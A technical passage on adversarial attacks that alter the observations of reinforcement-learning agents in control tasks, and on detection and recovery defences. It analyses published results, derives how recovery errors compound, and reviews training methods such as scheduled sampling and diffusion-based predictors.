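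The study used three timing rules: random, with a 50% chance of attack at each step; high value; and preference gap, measured in action values. The preference-gap attack also capped the number of attacks per episode, at 50 in cart-pole. The table gives average scores over 200 episodes.

| Task | No attack | Random timing | High value | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200.0 | 116.7 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
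| Acrobot | −141.0 | −171.1 | −178.2 | −180.2 |
| Mountain car | −99.0 | −149.9 | −188.7 | −154.4 |
| Taxi | 7.8 | −2.3 | −51.4 | −11.1 |

In cart-pole, the alterations in an episode totaled 43.5 under random timing, 20.4 under high-value timing and 22.3 under preference-gap timing. The two targeted attacks did more damage with about half the total alteration, making the pole fall in less than half the time. Much of the reduction in total alteration came from the shorter episodes. Dividing the totals by the average episode length gives 0.37, 0.40 and 0.42 per step, so the targeted attacks' alterations were no smaller on average.

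### Perfect and real recovery compared

In the perfect-recovery test, the agent received the true state whenever the detector flagged an observation. The detector therefore compared each new observation with an accurate previous state, unless it had just missed an attack. Villanueva and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of altered observations flagged and the share of clean ones accepted. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

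In the real-recovery test, the agent received the recovery model's replacements instead. The results are on a scale where 0 means the agent did no better than without a defence and 1 means it did as well as without an attack. The table shows both tests for cart-pole, with each number rescaled by its minimum and maximum in the record.

| Detector | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, high value | Accuracy, preference gap | Recovery, random | Recovery, high value | Recovery, preference gap |
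|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.11 | 1.00 |
| KNN-Hyper | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.12 | 0.99 |
| KNN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian mixture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.71 | −0.07 | −0.29 |
| k-means, global | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| k-means, local | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| One-class SVM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
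| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1.00 |

Six detectors had a balanced accuracy of 1.00 under high-value timing when the recovery was perfect. With real replacements, all six scored slightly below zero. Yet with the same recovery model, DBSCAN and several others recovered all or nearly all of the loss under the other two timing rules. The replacements were therefore good enough for some attack patterns, but not for high-value timing.

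Detection was easy in cart-pole because a well-balanced pole moves very little. After rescaling, normal values lie between 0 and 1, and a value outside this range is a strong sign of an attack. When Villanueva and colleagues rescaled by the mean and standard deviation instead, DBSCAN's accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.67, and its recovery score under random timing fell to −2.86.

That alternative scaling worked better in most of the other cases. With it, DBSCAN recovered nearly everything in mountain car, scoring 0.97 to 1.01 across the three attacks. It scored between 0.64 and 0.93 in taxi.

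### What a negative recovery score means

The recovery scale comes from Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two average scores by the uncertainty in that difference. Let $t_A$ compare the undefended agent under attack with the agent that faces no attack, and let $t_D$ compare the defended agent with it. The recovery score is

$$\frac{t_D - t_A}{-t_A}$$

The cart-pole agent scored exactly 200 in every episode without an attack, which makes the formula simpler. For equal numbers of episodes, it becomes

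$$1 - \frac{200-m_D}{200-m_A}\cdot\frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_D}$$

where $m$ is the average score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts $A$ and $D$ stand for the undefended and defended agents under attack. The score therefore isn't simply the share of the lost reward that the defence recovered. It also falls if the defended agent's results become more consistent.

DBSCAN's score of −0.11 may not mean that the defence made things worse. The same average as without a defence, with a standard deviation about 10% smaller, would give this score. DBSCAN could also have improved the average, but this seems unlikely. If it had recovered half of the lost reward, a score of −0.11 would require a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 22 for the undefended agent. The natural interpretation, which Villanueva and colleagues share, is that DBSCAN recovered none of the lost reward.

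The Gaussian mixture's value of −1.71 is harder to interpret. If the scores had varied as much as they did without a defence, their average would have been below zero, which is impossible in cart-pole. The scores must have varied less, so −1.71 overstates the damage. A value near 1 is much easier to interpret, because the average score must be close to 200 unless the scores vary enormously.

### Why high-value timing defeated the defence

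Villanueva and colleagues explain that the high-value rule leads to attacks on many steps in a row, so that "the recovered state error starts accumulating until the detector starts failing". In cart-pole, a well-balanced pole has a high value from the start of the episode, so the errors can start early and affect every later step.

The attack settings support this. The high-value attack began when the action value passed 40. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 40 corresponds to about 51 more steps of balancing. For an agent that normally lasts all 200 steps, the action value should be above 40 from the first step.

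A successful defence can also prolong the attack. If it keeps the pole upright, the value stays high, so the attacker keeps attacking. The agent then has to balance the pole using only estimates, with no accurate observations to correct them.

The recovery model also can't show the pole leaning further than it ever did in the record, because each replacement is an average of states from normal running. Most of those states probably had the pole nearly upright. If the real pole leans unusually far during a run of attacks, the agent may receive an estimate that shows it closer to upright and fail to correct the lean. The reward doesn't help the search either, because every step of cart-pole earns 1.

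In acrobot, high values come at the end of an episode instead. The agent loses 1 point per step until the free end of the arm reaches the target height, and the attack began at an action value of −27, about 31 steps from the finish. Villanueva and colleagues point out that the arm is moving fast enough by then to finish without perfect recovery. DBSCAN scored 1.04 against this attack, but only 0.62 under random timing and 0.74 under preference-gap timing, even though its balanced accuracy was at least 0.97 against all three.

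The ranking of the attacks is therefore reversed between the two tasks, with high-value timing the hardest to recover from in cart-pole and the easiest in acrobot. This fits the idea that errors do more harm when they start early. Mountain car is similar to acrobot in this respect, as its high-value attack began about 16 steps from the goal and the defence recovered almost all of the loss.

Some acrobot scores were well above 1, up to 1.51, so the defended agent did better under attack than the original agent did without one. This may be because the original policy was weak. It averaged −141, while the Farama Foundation, which maintains the current version of the task, gives −100 as the reward threshold. Changing some of a weak policy's actions, as the defence does, could improve its score by chance.

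### How a replacement can cause false alarms

The Gaussian mixture failed in cart-pole even when attacks came at random. Villanueva and colleagues think it had fitted the recorded transitions too closely. This did no harm in the perfect-recovery test, but in the real-recovery test a slightly inaccurate replacement became the previous state in the next transition, and the detector no longer classified that transition as normal.

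Recovery errors can continue after an attack stops. Suppose the attacker alters one observation and leaves the next one clean. The detector compares the clean observation with an inaccurate estimate of the previous state, flags it and replaces it with another estimate. That estimate then makes the following clean observation look suspicious too. One attack could start a long series of false alarms, and the agent would lose accurate observations.

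Villanueva and colleagues suggest using fewer distributions in the mixture, so that the detector accepts slightly unusual transitions. That should reduce these false alarms, but a more tolerant detector may also miss more attacks. They tried between 256 and 2,048 distributions and reported the best result, so even the best setting failed in cart-pole.

### Other explanations for the cart-pole result

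The comparison between the two tests is strong evidence that imperfect replacements caused the failure, but weaker evidence that the errors grew from step to step. The study doesn't report the recovery error at each step, or the detector's accuracy while the agent was using real replacements. A replacement error of constant size could also make the pole fall if it kept pushing the agent in the wrong direction, and regular clean observations would then let the agent correct its course. Measuring the error at the first, second, tenth and fiftieth steps of a run would show whether it grew.

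The preference-gap attack could alter at most 50 observations, so an agent that survived all 200 steps had at least 150 clean ones. The high-value attack had no limit. DBSCAN's success against one attack and failure against the other could therefore reflect the number of altered observations as well as their order.

Random timing helps to separate the two. Over 200 steps, it produces about 100 attacks, twice as many as the preference-gap rule allows, and DBSCAN still scored 0.96. These attacks come in runs that average two steps, and the longest run in an episode is usually about seven steps. The defence could evidently cope with many attacks when clean observations came often enough. But the high-value attack may have altered nearly all 200 observations, so it probably differed from random timing in the number of attacks as well as the length of the runs.

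The attacks were also milder than they could have been. Wu and colleagues describe optimised alterations as the usual method, but these attackers added random noise at carefully chosen moments. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), random noise of up to 0.5 in each number reduced the score of a cart-pole agent with a neural network from 200 to 145. Alterations of only 0.075, aimed at making the agent take the worse action, reduced it to 105.

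This casts more doubt on the successful results than on the failure. An attacker who needs only small alterations could be harder to detect, so the accuracies of 1.00 might not hold. But once the detector has flagged an observation, the type of alteration does not affect the replacement, because the recovery model does not use the altered values. Better alterations would therefore not help the defence against the high-value attack.

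The choice of parameters has a similar effect. Villanueva and colleagues set the threshold using only clean data, but they tried several settings for most detectors and eight values of $k$ for the recovery model, then reported the best results under attack. For KNN alone, they tried 240 combinations with each type of scaling. Someone who had to choose settings before an attack might score worse than the published results. For high-value timing in cart-pole, this selection makes the failure more convincing, because the best score from any detector was still 0.12.

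None of the attackers took the defence into account, so the experiment doesn't establish that avoiding neural networks protects the defence from an adaptive attacker. The use of binned policies also limits how far the results apply to neural network policies, which can respond quite differently to small input errors.

Villanueva and colleagues expected that a more accurate recovery model would fix the problem of consecutive attacks, but they didn't test one. Three of them returned to detection in the 2024 clustering study, where Majadas and colleagues left the reconstruction of attacked transitions to future work.

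## Why recovery errors grow, and when they stop

Villanueva and colleagues blamed accumulating recovery errors for the failure in cart-pole, but they didn't report the error at each step. A short calculation shows how large these errors can get in the worst case and when they stop growing on their own.

An error in one replacement can affect later steps in three ways:

- Through the next recovery: the recovery model starts from the replacement, so its next output inherits the error.
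- Through the detector: the detector compares the next observation with a prediction based on the replacement, and may reject a clean observation.
- Through the action: the agent acts on the replacement, and a wrong action can move the true state to a region where the recovery model has little data.

Some designs avoid one or two of these.

| Recovery model | Through the next recovery | Through the detector | Through the action |
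|---|---|---|---|
| Frame predictor (Lin and colleagues) | No, it predicts from received frames | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Recurrent denoiser (Xiong and colleagues) | Partly, through its running memory | No, the detector reads received observations | Yes |
| Dynamics model (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest neighbours (Villanueva and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 200-frame Atari runs were a mild test of accumulation, because the frame predictor never takes its own outputs as input. Errors can still accumulate through the agent's actions in any design, because every defended agent acts on the replacement observations.

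### Predictions that start from predictions

Let $f(s,a)$ be the true next state after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $G(s,a)$ be the recovery model's prediction of it. The worst-case recovery error depends on two numbers. The one-step error $e$ is the largest difference between $G(s,a)$ and $f(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The stretch factor $L$, or Lipschitz constant, is the most that one step can multiply the distance between two states when the agent takes the same action in both.

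Let $E_k$ be the largest possible recovery error after $k$ consecutive predictions. The latest prediction can be wrong because it started from an inaccurate state $\hat s$ and because the model itself is imperfect. The two errors add up to at most

$$\lVert G(\hat s,a) - f(s,a)\rVert \le \underbrace{\lVert f(\hat s,a) - f(s,a)\rVert}_{\le\, L E_{k-1}} + \underbrace{\lVert G(\hat s,a) - f(\hat s,a)\rVert}_{\le\, e}$$

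If the last observation before the attack was accurate, $E_0 = 0$. Then $E_1 = e$, $E_2 = e(1+L)$, and in general

$$E_k = e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

or simply $ke$ when $L = 1$. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same formula for environments with random transitions. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance by which the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. $L$ can be the stretch factor of either the environment or the model, whichever is smaller.

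The table shows the worst case for a one-step error of 0.01.

| Consecutive predictions | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.260 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.200 | 1.867 |

When $L$ is 0.9, every step removes a tenth of the old error, and the total error never exceeds $e/(1-L) = 0.1$. When $L$ is 1.2, the old error grows by a fifth at every step, and after 20 steps it is far larger than the errors the model added in the last few steps.

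When attacks are scattered and the detector accepts a clean observation after each one, every prediction starts from an accurate state and the error never exceeds 0.01, whatever the value of $L$. The largest recovery error can therefore be 26 times greater for ten consecutive attacks than for ten isolated ones. This assumes that one observation contains the whole state, as in cart-pole, where it includes the velocities. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the recovery model would need several clean frames in a row to have an accurate starting state again.

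Villanueva and colleagues expected a more accurate recovery model to solve the problem of consecutive attacks. By this formula, how much it would help depends on $L$. Halving the one-step error to 0.005 halves every number in the table. When $L = 1$, the agent could then get through 20 attacked steps instead of 10 before the error reached 0.1. When $L = 1.2$, the better model would add little time because the environment itself magnifies errors. The error would reach 0.26 after 13 or 14 steps instead of 10.

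### Why good control doesn't help

An agent's skill at balancing the pole does not keep the error small, because $L$ describes two states under the same action. The agent chooses one push based on the estimated angle, and that push moves both the real pole and the estimated one. The policy corrects the lean of the estimated pole, but the gap between the two poles grows as it would if nobody were balancing either of them.

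Under the standard cart-pole equations, with a time step of 0.02 seconds, this growth is about 8% per step when the pole is near upright. If each prediction adds an error of 0.001 radians to the angle, always in the same direction, the real pole could reach the 12-degree limit after roughly 50 steps, even if the estimated pole stayed upright. The high-value attack on cart-pole could last up to 200 steps.

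In the enchanting attack that Xiong and colleagues tested, the attacker's planning errors don't build up, because it uses only the first action of each plan and then plans again from the true state. The defence can't start again from the true state until it accepts a clean observation.

### Rejecting clean observations

The detector decides when that happens, and an inaccurate record can make it decide wrongly. Suppose it rejects any observation more than 0.05 from the prediction. After $k$ attacked steps, the attacker stops and the next observation is clean. The detector compares it with a prediction that may be wrong by $E_{k+1}$, so it can reject the clean observation if

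$$E_{k+1} > 0.05$$

With $e = 0.01$, this can happen after 3 attacked steps when $L = 1.2$, after 5 when $L = 1$, and after 6 when $L = 0.9$.

The agent then stores another prediction instead of the clean observation, and the error can keep growing without any further attack. When $L = 1.2$ and the attack lasted three steps, the prediction error can be 0.054 at the first clean observation, 0.074 at the second and 0.099 at the third. The detector may reject all three observations, and the agent cannot distinguish this from a continuing attack.

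This is a worst case, and prediction errors may partly cancel. A single accepted observation also ends the problem by restoring an accurate record. But when $L$ is above 1, the longer the defence goes without accepting an observation, the less likely its prediction is to fall within 0.05 of the truth by chance.

When $L$ is below 1, the prediction error never exceeds $e/(1-L)$, so a detector with a threshold at or above that value never rejects a clean observation. For the numbers here, this requires an $L$ of 0.8 or less. Raising the threshold also helps, but less when $L$ is larger. Doubling it to 0.1 increases the number of attacked steps the defence can tolerate from 4 to about 9 when $L = 1$, but adds only three when $L = 1.2$. A higher threshold would also let larger alterations go undetected.

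Missed attacks can cause the same trouble sooner. Suppose the attacker shifts one observation by 0.04. The prediction is off by at most 0.01, so the altered observation lies no more than 0.05 from it and the detector accepts it. The record now contains an error of 0.04. When $L = 1.2$, the next prediction can be wrong by

$$1.2 \times 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.058$$

which is enough to reject a clean observation after one attacked step instead of three. An adaptive attacker might therefore prefer small alterations that pass the detector to large ones that trigger it.

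To stop rejecting clean observations, the defence could compare rejected observations with each other. Clean observations follow plausibly from one another even if none of them fits the record. After enough rejected observations that follow this pattern, the detector could discard the record and start again. However, an attacker could use this rule to get a plausible false sequence accepted, like those in the attacks that Franzmeyer and colleagues studied.

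### Giving weight to the current observation

Suppose the recovery model averages the flagged observation and its own prediction, as in the earlier cart-pole example, with weights $w$ and $1-w$. If the attacker can alter the observation by at most $\epsilon$, the error satisfies

$$E_k \le (1-w)(L E_{k-1} + e) + w\,\epsilon$$

With half weight, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $L = 1.2$, the right-hand side becomes $0.6\,E_{k-1} + 0.03$. The error starts at 0.03 and approaches

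$$\frac{0.03}{1-0.6} = 0.075$$

however long the attack lasts. The error stays bounded whenever $(1-w)L$ is below 1, so for this value of $L$ any weight above one sixth is enough. The price is a larger error at the start. Pure prediction has a smaller worst-case error for the first four steps and a larger one from the fifth.

The weighting also lets the agent recover after the attack, whereas under pure prediction the detector might never accept a clean observation. Suppose the error has reached 0.075 and the observations are clean again. The next prediction can be wrong by 0.10, so the detector rejects the first clean observation. Half of the replacement now comes from an accurate source, so the replacement's error is at most 0.05. After two more rejections, the stored error is at most 0.026 and the next prediction error at most 0.041, so the detector accepts the fourth clean observation.

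Predicting from received observations, as the frame predictor does, also keeps the error bounded. If the model uses only the last received observation, its error is at most $L\epsilon + e$ at every step. The table compares the options for $L = 1.2$, $e = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$.

| What the agent acts on | First attacked step | Tenth attacked step | Limit in a long attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from its own earlier outputs | 0.010 | 0.260 | None |
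| Prediction from the last received observation | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Equal mix of its own prediction and the current observation | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| The altered observation itself | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

In a long attack, the altered observation has a smaller worst-case error than any of the recovered ones. A fixed weighting can do better only if $L$ is below $1 - e/\epsilon$, which is 0.8 here. So when the environment preserves or magnifies errors, none of these recovery models can guarantee a replacement closer to the true observation than the altered one.

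Recovery errors don't justify switching the defence off, because they usually do less harm than deliberate alterations of the same size. A trained denoiser can also do better than a fixed average by learning what typical alterations look like. Xiong and colleagues measured average errors well below the attack budget, although an average over many steps can hide a few large errors.

### Wrong actions and unfamiliar states

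So far, $e$ has been a constant. In practice, a recovery model is most accurate in states like its training data, and a wrong action can take the agent to unfamiliar states. The bound is proportional to $e$, so if the one-step error triples in those states, the worst case there triples too.

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. The program's own actions determine which states it visits next, so one mistake may lead to a state that the expert never visited, where the program is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell show in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the episode's length.

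Suppose the program disagrees with the expert with probability $q$ in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the program's expected extra cost is at most

$$T^2 q$$

Roughly, the program has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, each with probability about $q$, and after that mistake it may do badly at up to $T$ steps. For $T = 500$ and $q = 0.001$, the bound is 250. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the program would average 0.5 mistakes.

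Quadratic growth can really occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that resembles a recovery model in a run of attacks. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. It has an error rate of $q$ when it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output. The expected number of mistakes can then be

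$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2q)^{T+1}}{4q} + \frac{1}{2}$$

which is about 92 for the same $T$ and $q$. That is well below the bound of 250 but more than 180 times the 0.5 mistakes that the error rate suggests.

A defended agent resembles the imitator. The "expert" is the same policy acting on true states, and a mistake is a step at which the replacement leads to a different action. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because it assumes that the action depends only on the current state, while a replacement also depends on earlier ones. Still, a recovery model that rarely changes the agent's action on recorded clean episodes may change it much more often once the agent has started making mistakes.

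Ross and colleagues also identify when the loss grows only in proportion to $T$. Let $q'$ be the mistake rate in the states that the program itself reaches, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

$$u\,T\,q'$$

The proof adds up the differences in cost as the expert takes over one step earlier each time. If the expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u = 5$ and a mistake rate that stays at 0.001, the bound for 500 steps is 2.5 instead of 250.

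Both conditions matter. In cart-pole, $u$ is large if the pole ever comes close to falling, and $q'$ may be much higher than $q$ if the recovery model was trained only on normal runs. One remedy is to train it on states that the defended agent reaches.

### From a change in action to a loss of reward

The bound on the robustness gap from Zhang and colleagues also applies to replacements. Let $D$ be the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities at any true state and at a replacement for it. The loss is at most $\alpha D$, where $\alpha$ was about 19,800 in the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.99$. $\alpha$ is large almost entirely because of the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000. A discount factor of 0.99 makes roughly the next 100 steps count, so $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is the discounted counterpart of $T^2$.

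The proof covers only attackers whose alteration depends on the current true state alone, whereas a replacement observation also depends on the past. The bound still applies if every replacement stays within the permitted distance of the true state, because using the past can't increase the worst-case damage to a fixed policy without memory. For a run of attacks, the permitted distance must be at least the largest recovery error, which may be 0.26 rather than 0.01.

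The quadratic factor again reflects an assumption about how costly mistakes are. At a true state $s$ with replacement $\hat s$, the expected loss from the agent's choice of action is

$$\sum_a \bigl[\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid \hat s)\bigr]\,Q_\pi(s,a) \le D\,u$$

where $u$ is now the largest difference between the values of two actions in any state the agent reaches. Adding up the discounted losses over all steps gives

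$$\text{loss} \le \frac{D\,u}{1-\gamma}$$

If the replacements shift the action probabilities by at most 5 percentage points and no wrong action loses more than 2, the total loss is at most 10 out of a possible 100. The general bound gives 990 for the same shift, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100. The tighter bound is also uninformative if a single wrong action could lose all 100, since it then rises to 500. An attacker who waits for critical moments is looking for states where a wrong action loses a lot, which are the states where $u$ is large.

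### Measured growth in learned models

Researchers who train environment models for planning have studied this problem for years, usually calling it compounding error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes error that grows with the square of the prediction horizon as a major issue in model learning. Most of this work involves no attacker, but a planner looking 20 steps ahead and a recovery model in a 20-step attack both have to predict from their own earlier predictions.

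Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction errors grew in several systems. The simplest was a linear system whose state is three numbers. Each state is a matrix times the previous state, plus the effect of a random action and a little noise. A disturbance eventually dies out if the matrix's eigenvalue is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. They trained neural networks on 100 recorded sequences and tested them on another 100, feeding each prediction back in as the next input.

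In clearly stable systems, the error soon levelled off. It rose quickly as the eigenvalue approached 1, and above 1 it diverged too fast to plot. More noise in the system increased the error but not how fast it grew, much as a larger $e$ would. Changing the network's depth, size and training made little difference in this system. The environment's dynamics mattered more than the choice of model, which is consistent with the formula for $E_k$.

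Their simulated robots provide some evidence that errors also depend on how much data the model has for similar states. When the model started from the true state each time, its one-step error fell as the controller brought the robot towards its target, where the model had more data. In the linear system, though, the error didn't increase later in the sequences, where data was sparser. Sparse data therefore seems to increase error in some systems but not all.

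### Where worst-case bounds overstate the growth

$L$ is the largest stretch anywhere in the environment, even if it occurs in only a few places. In Asadi and colleagues' example of a grid world with obstacles, $L = 2$ because two neighbouring positions can end up two cells apart if an obstacle blocks one move and not the other. Elsewhere, both positions shift by one cell and the distance between them stays the same. With $L = 2$ and a one-step error of one cell, the formula allows an error of 1,023 cells after ten steps, far more than the width of a small grid.

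$L$ also describes a single step, and a system that stretches errors at first may shrink them later. Suppose a state consists of two numbers that change as follows:

$$x' = 0.5x + y, \qquad y' = 0.5y$$

If both numbers are off by 0.01, $x$ is off by 0.015 after one step, so $L = 1.5$. With a new error of up to 0.01 in each number at every step, the formula bounds the total error at 1.13 after ten steps. The true worst case never exceeds 0.06, because the error in $y$ halves each time and soon adds almost nothing to the error in $x$. In the linear systems that Lambert and colleagues tested, a single step could similarly multiply an error by up to about 3, yet the errors in stable systems levelled off.

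The formula also assumes that every new error makes the total worse. Asadi and colleagues show that this can happen, for example when a linear model is always wrong by the same amount in the same direction. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would partly cancel. For $L = 1$, the typical total after ten errors of 0.01 would be about 0.03 instead of 0.10. Learned models probably fall between these two cases, since a network tends to make similar mistakes in similar states.

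Making the recovery model smoother can lower the bound, but it can also make each prediction less accurate. Suppose the environment stretches distances by a factor of 1.2 and the model by at most 1. For two states a distance of 1 apart, the true next states are 1.2 apart and the predicted ones at most 1, so at least one prediction is wrong by 0.1 or more. Ten steps at $L = 1$ then allow an error of 1.0, compared with 0.26 for the accurate but less smooth model. Asadi and colleagues found this trade-off when they trained models of cart-pole and a swinging pendulum with different limits on the network's weights, then trained policies inside those models. The policies did best in the real tasks when the limit was intermediate.

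Errors may level off only after the predictions have become useless for control, which Lambert and colleagues report was usually the case. In their linear system, a model that always predicted zero did about as well as the neural network, partly because the random actions had effects that the network could not learn. Removing those effects made the predictions about 100 times more accurate, but the errors grew in a similar pattern. Even a bounded error can be very large. For example, a cart-pole agent that always received zeros would observe a motionless, upright pole while the real one fell.

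A planner can limit accumulated error by not looking too far ahead. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes estimating how the model's error builds up from each state and choosing the planning horizon accordingly. A defended agent could use the same estimate to judge how long its replacement observations are likely to remain useful. But it can't shorten the horizon, because the attacker decides how many steps in a row to attack.

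## Training a recovery model on its own outputs

Recovery models usually learn from recordings of normal operation, where every past observation is accurate. During consecutive attacks, the past observations include the model's own estimates, which contain errors that never appeared in training. Feeding the model its own outputs during training can reduce this mismatch.

### What a model learns from an accurate past

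Consider again a recovery model that averages its own prediction with the current observation, giving the observation a weight $w$. This time, the errors are random and independent instead of worst-case. A prediction that starts from an accurate state has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.01, the noise in the observation has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the stretch factor $L$ is 1.2. If the prediction's typical error is $p$ and the noise is $\sigma$, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

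$$w = \frac{p^2}{p^2+\sigma^2}$$

When every past state in the training data is accurate, $p$ is always 0.01 and the model learns to give the observation a weight of about 4%. In use, each prediction starts from the previous estimate, so $p$ is larger. Because the observation gets so little weight, error from earlier steps grows by about 15% per step. By the eighth step, the typical error is 0.051, so the agent would do better to use the noisy observation directly.

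A model that trains on its own outputs can learn that its predictions are less reliable than they would be with an accurate past. In this example, the best weight for long use is about 36% on the model's own record. This raises the typical error at the first step from 0.010 to 0.019, but the error settles at 0.030. Training on an accurate past therefore makes the model rely too much on its own record.

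### Scheduled sampling and Data as Demonstrator

Networks that write text one word at a time have the same problem. In training, such a network receives the correct previous word, but in use it receives the word it has just produced. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed flipping a weighted coin for every word during training. With probability $p_i$ the network receives the correct previous word, and otherwise it receives its own. The probability starts near 1 and falls as training continues, for example according to

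$$p_i = \frac{k}{k+e^{i/k}}$$

where $i$ counts the batches of training examples and a larger $k$ makes the change slower. The schedule matters because an untrained network produces nearly random words, which are poor material to learn from.

They tested this on a network that writes captions for photographs. BLEU-4 measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 |
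|---|---|
| Always correct | 28.8 |
| Correct at first, then increasingly the network's own | 30.6 |
| Correct at first, then increasingly a random word | 29.2 |
| Always the network's own | 11.2 |

Training with random words in place of some correct ones helped a little, so part of the gain came from practice with inaccurate input of any kind, but most of it came from practice with the network's own errors. Using only the network's own words from the beginning made the captions much worse. So did flipping the coin that chose between the correct word and the network's own once per caption instead of once per word.

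*Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) presents Data as Demonstrator, a method for training models that predict physical systems. The method runs the model for several steps on its own predictions, then uses the recorded sequence to supply the correct answer at each step. Suppose a pole's recorded angles are 1.00°, 1.10° and 1.21°, and the model predicts 1.15° for the second. The method adds a training example with 1.15° as the input and 1.21° as the correct output. It then retrains the model, generates new predictions and repeats the process.

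Venkatraman and colleagues treated this as imitation learning, with the recorded data as the expert, and proved a guarantee that links the training error to the error over many steps. The method improved predictions of dynamic systems and of moving textures in video. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to systems that respond to a controller's actions and used the resulting models to control simulated and physical robots.

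A model that only predicts can learn only a limited amount from these corrections. When its input is 1.15°, the true angle might be 1.15° or 1.10°, and the model cannot determine which. It can learn to compensate for errors that usually go in one direction, but correcting random errors requires new information, such as the current observation.

Another option is to avoid feeding outputs back into the model. Venkatraman (2017) distinguishes the iterative method, which repeats a one-step prediction, from the direct method, which predicts several steps ahead at once. *Diffusion World Model* (2024) uses the direct method, and its performance did not deteriorate even when it simulated 31 steps. A recovery model could likewise estimate the present state in one pass from the last reliable state and the actions taken since. Its errors could still grow as more time passed since that state, but it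 would not use its own estimates as input.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

The best-documented recovery model that trains on its own outputs is a diffusion model. To train one, researchers take a clean example $x$, such as an image or a list of sensor readings, and add random noise $\xi$ at one of $K$ strengths:

$$x^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\xi$$

The number $\bar\alpha_i$ is close to 1 for the weakest noise and falls as $i$ increases. A neural network receives $x^i$ and $i$ and learns to estimate the noise. Rearranging the equation then gives an estimate of the clean example:

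$$\tilde x = \frac{x^i - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\xi_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}$$

where $\xi_\theta$ is the network's estimate of $\xi$. Suppose the clean value is 0.5, $\bar\alpha_i$ is 0.99 and the noise is 0.4. The noisy value is about 0.537. If the network estimates the noise as 0.3, the estimate of the clean value is 0.510.

One large correction is often inaccurate when the noise is strong, so a diffusion model makes many small ones. After each correction except the last, it adds a little fresh noise. An image generator starts from pure noise and produces a different image each time because of the random noise along the way. To clean existing data, the model can start from the noisy data instead, which takes fewer steps.

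### The Diffusion Model-Based Predictor

Yang and Xu (2024) applied this approach to altered observations in *DMBP* (Diffusion Model-Based Predictor). They designed it for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without trying out actions. Training against a live attacker isn't directly possible in that setting, but a recovery model can learn from the same recordings as the agent.

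At each time step, the predictor treats the observation $o_t$ as the true state with noise added and removes the noise in ten diffusion steps. The network that estimates the noise also receives the agent's last action and the last four recovered states. It takes the most recent recovered state as a separate input because that state is most closely related to the current one. Yang and Xu found that the network estimated the noise poorly when it received the whole history directly.

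The diffusion steps involve random noise, so the output differs slightly on each run. The predictor therefore cleans each observation 50 times in parallel and averages the outputs. The agent acts on this average, $\hat s_t$, and the predictor stores it for the next step.

Ordinary training would use four true past states for every example. Yang and Xu identify this as the cause of severe error accumulation, because in use the past states are recovered ones. Their remedy is to train on stretches of $M$ consecutive steps:

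$$\text{loss} = \lVert \xi_\theta(s_t^i, a_{t-1}, h_{t-1}) - \xi_t\rVert^2 + \sum_{m=t+1}^{t+M-1}\lVert \xi_\theta(s_m^i, a_{m-1}, \tilde h_{m-1}) - \xi_m\rVert^2$$

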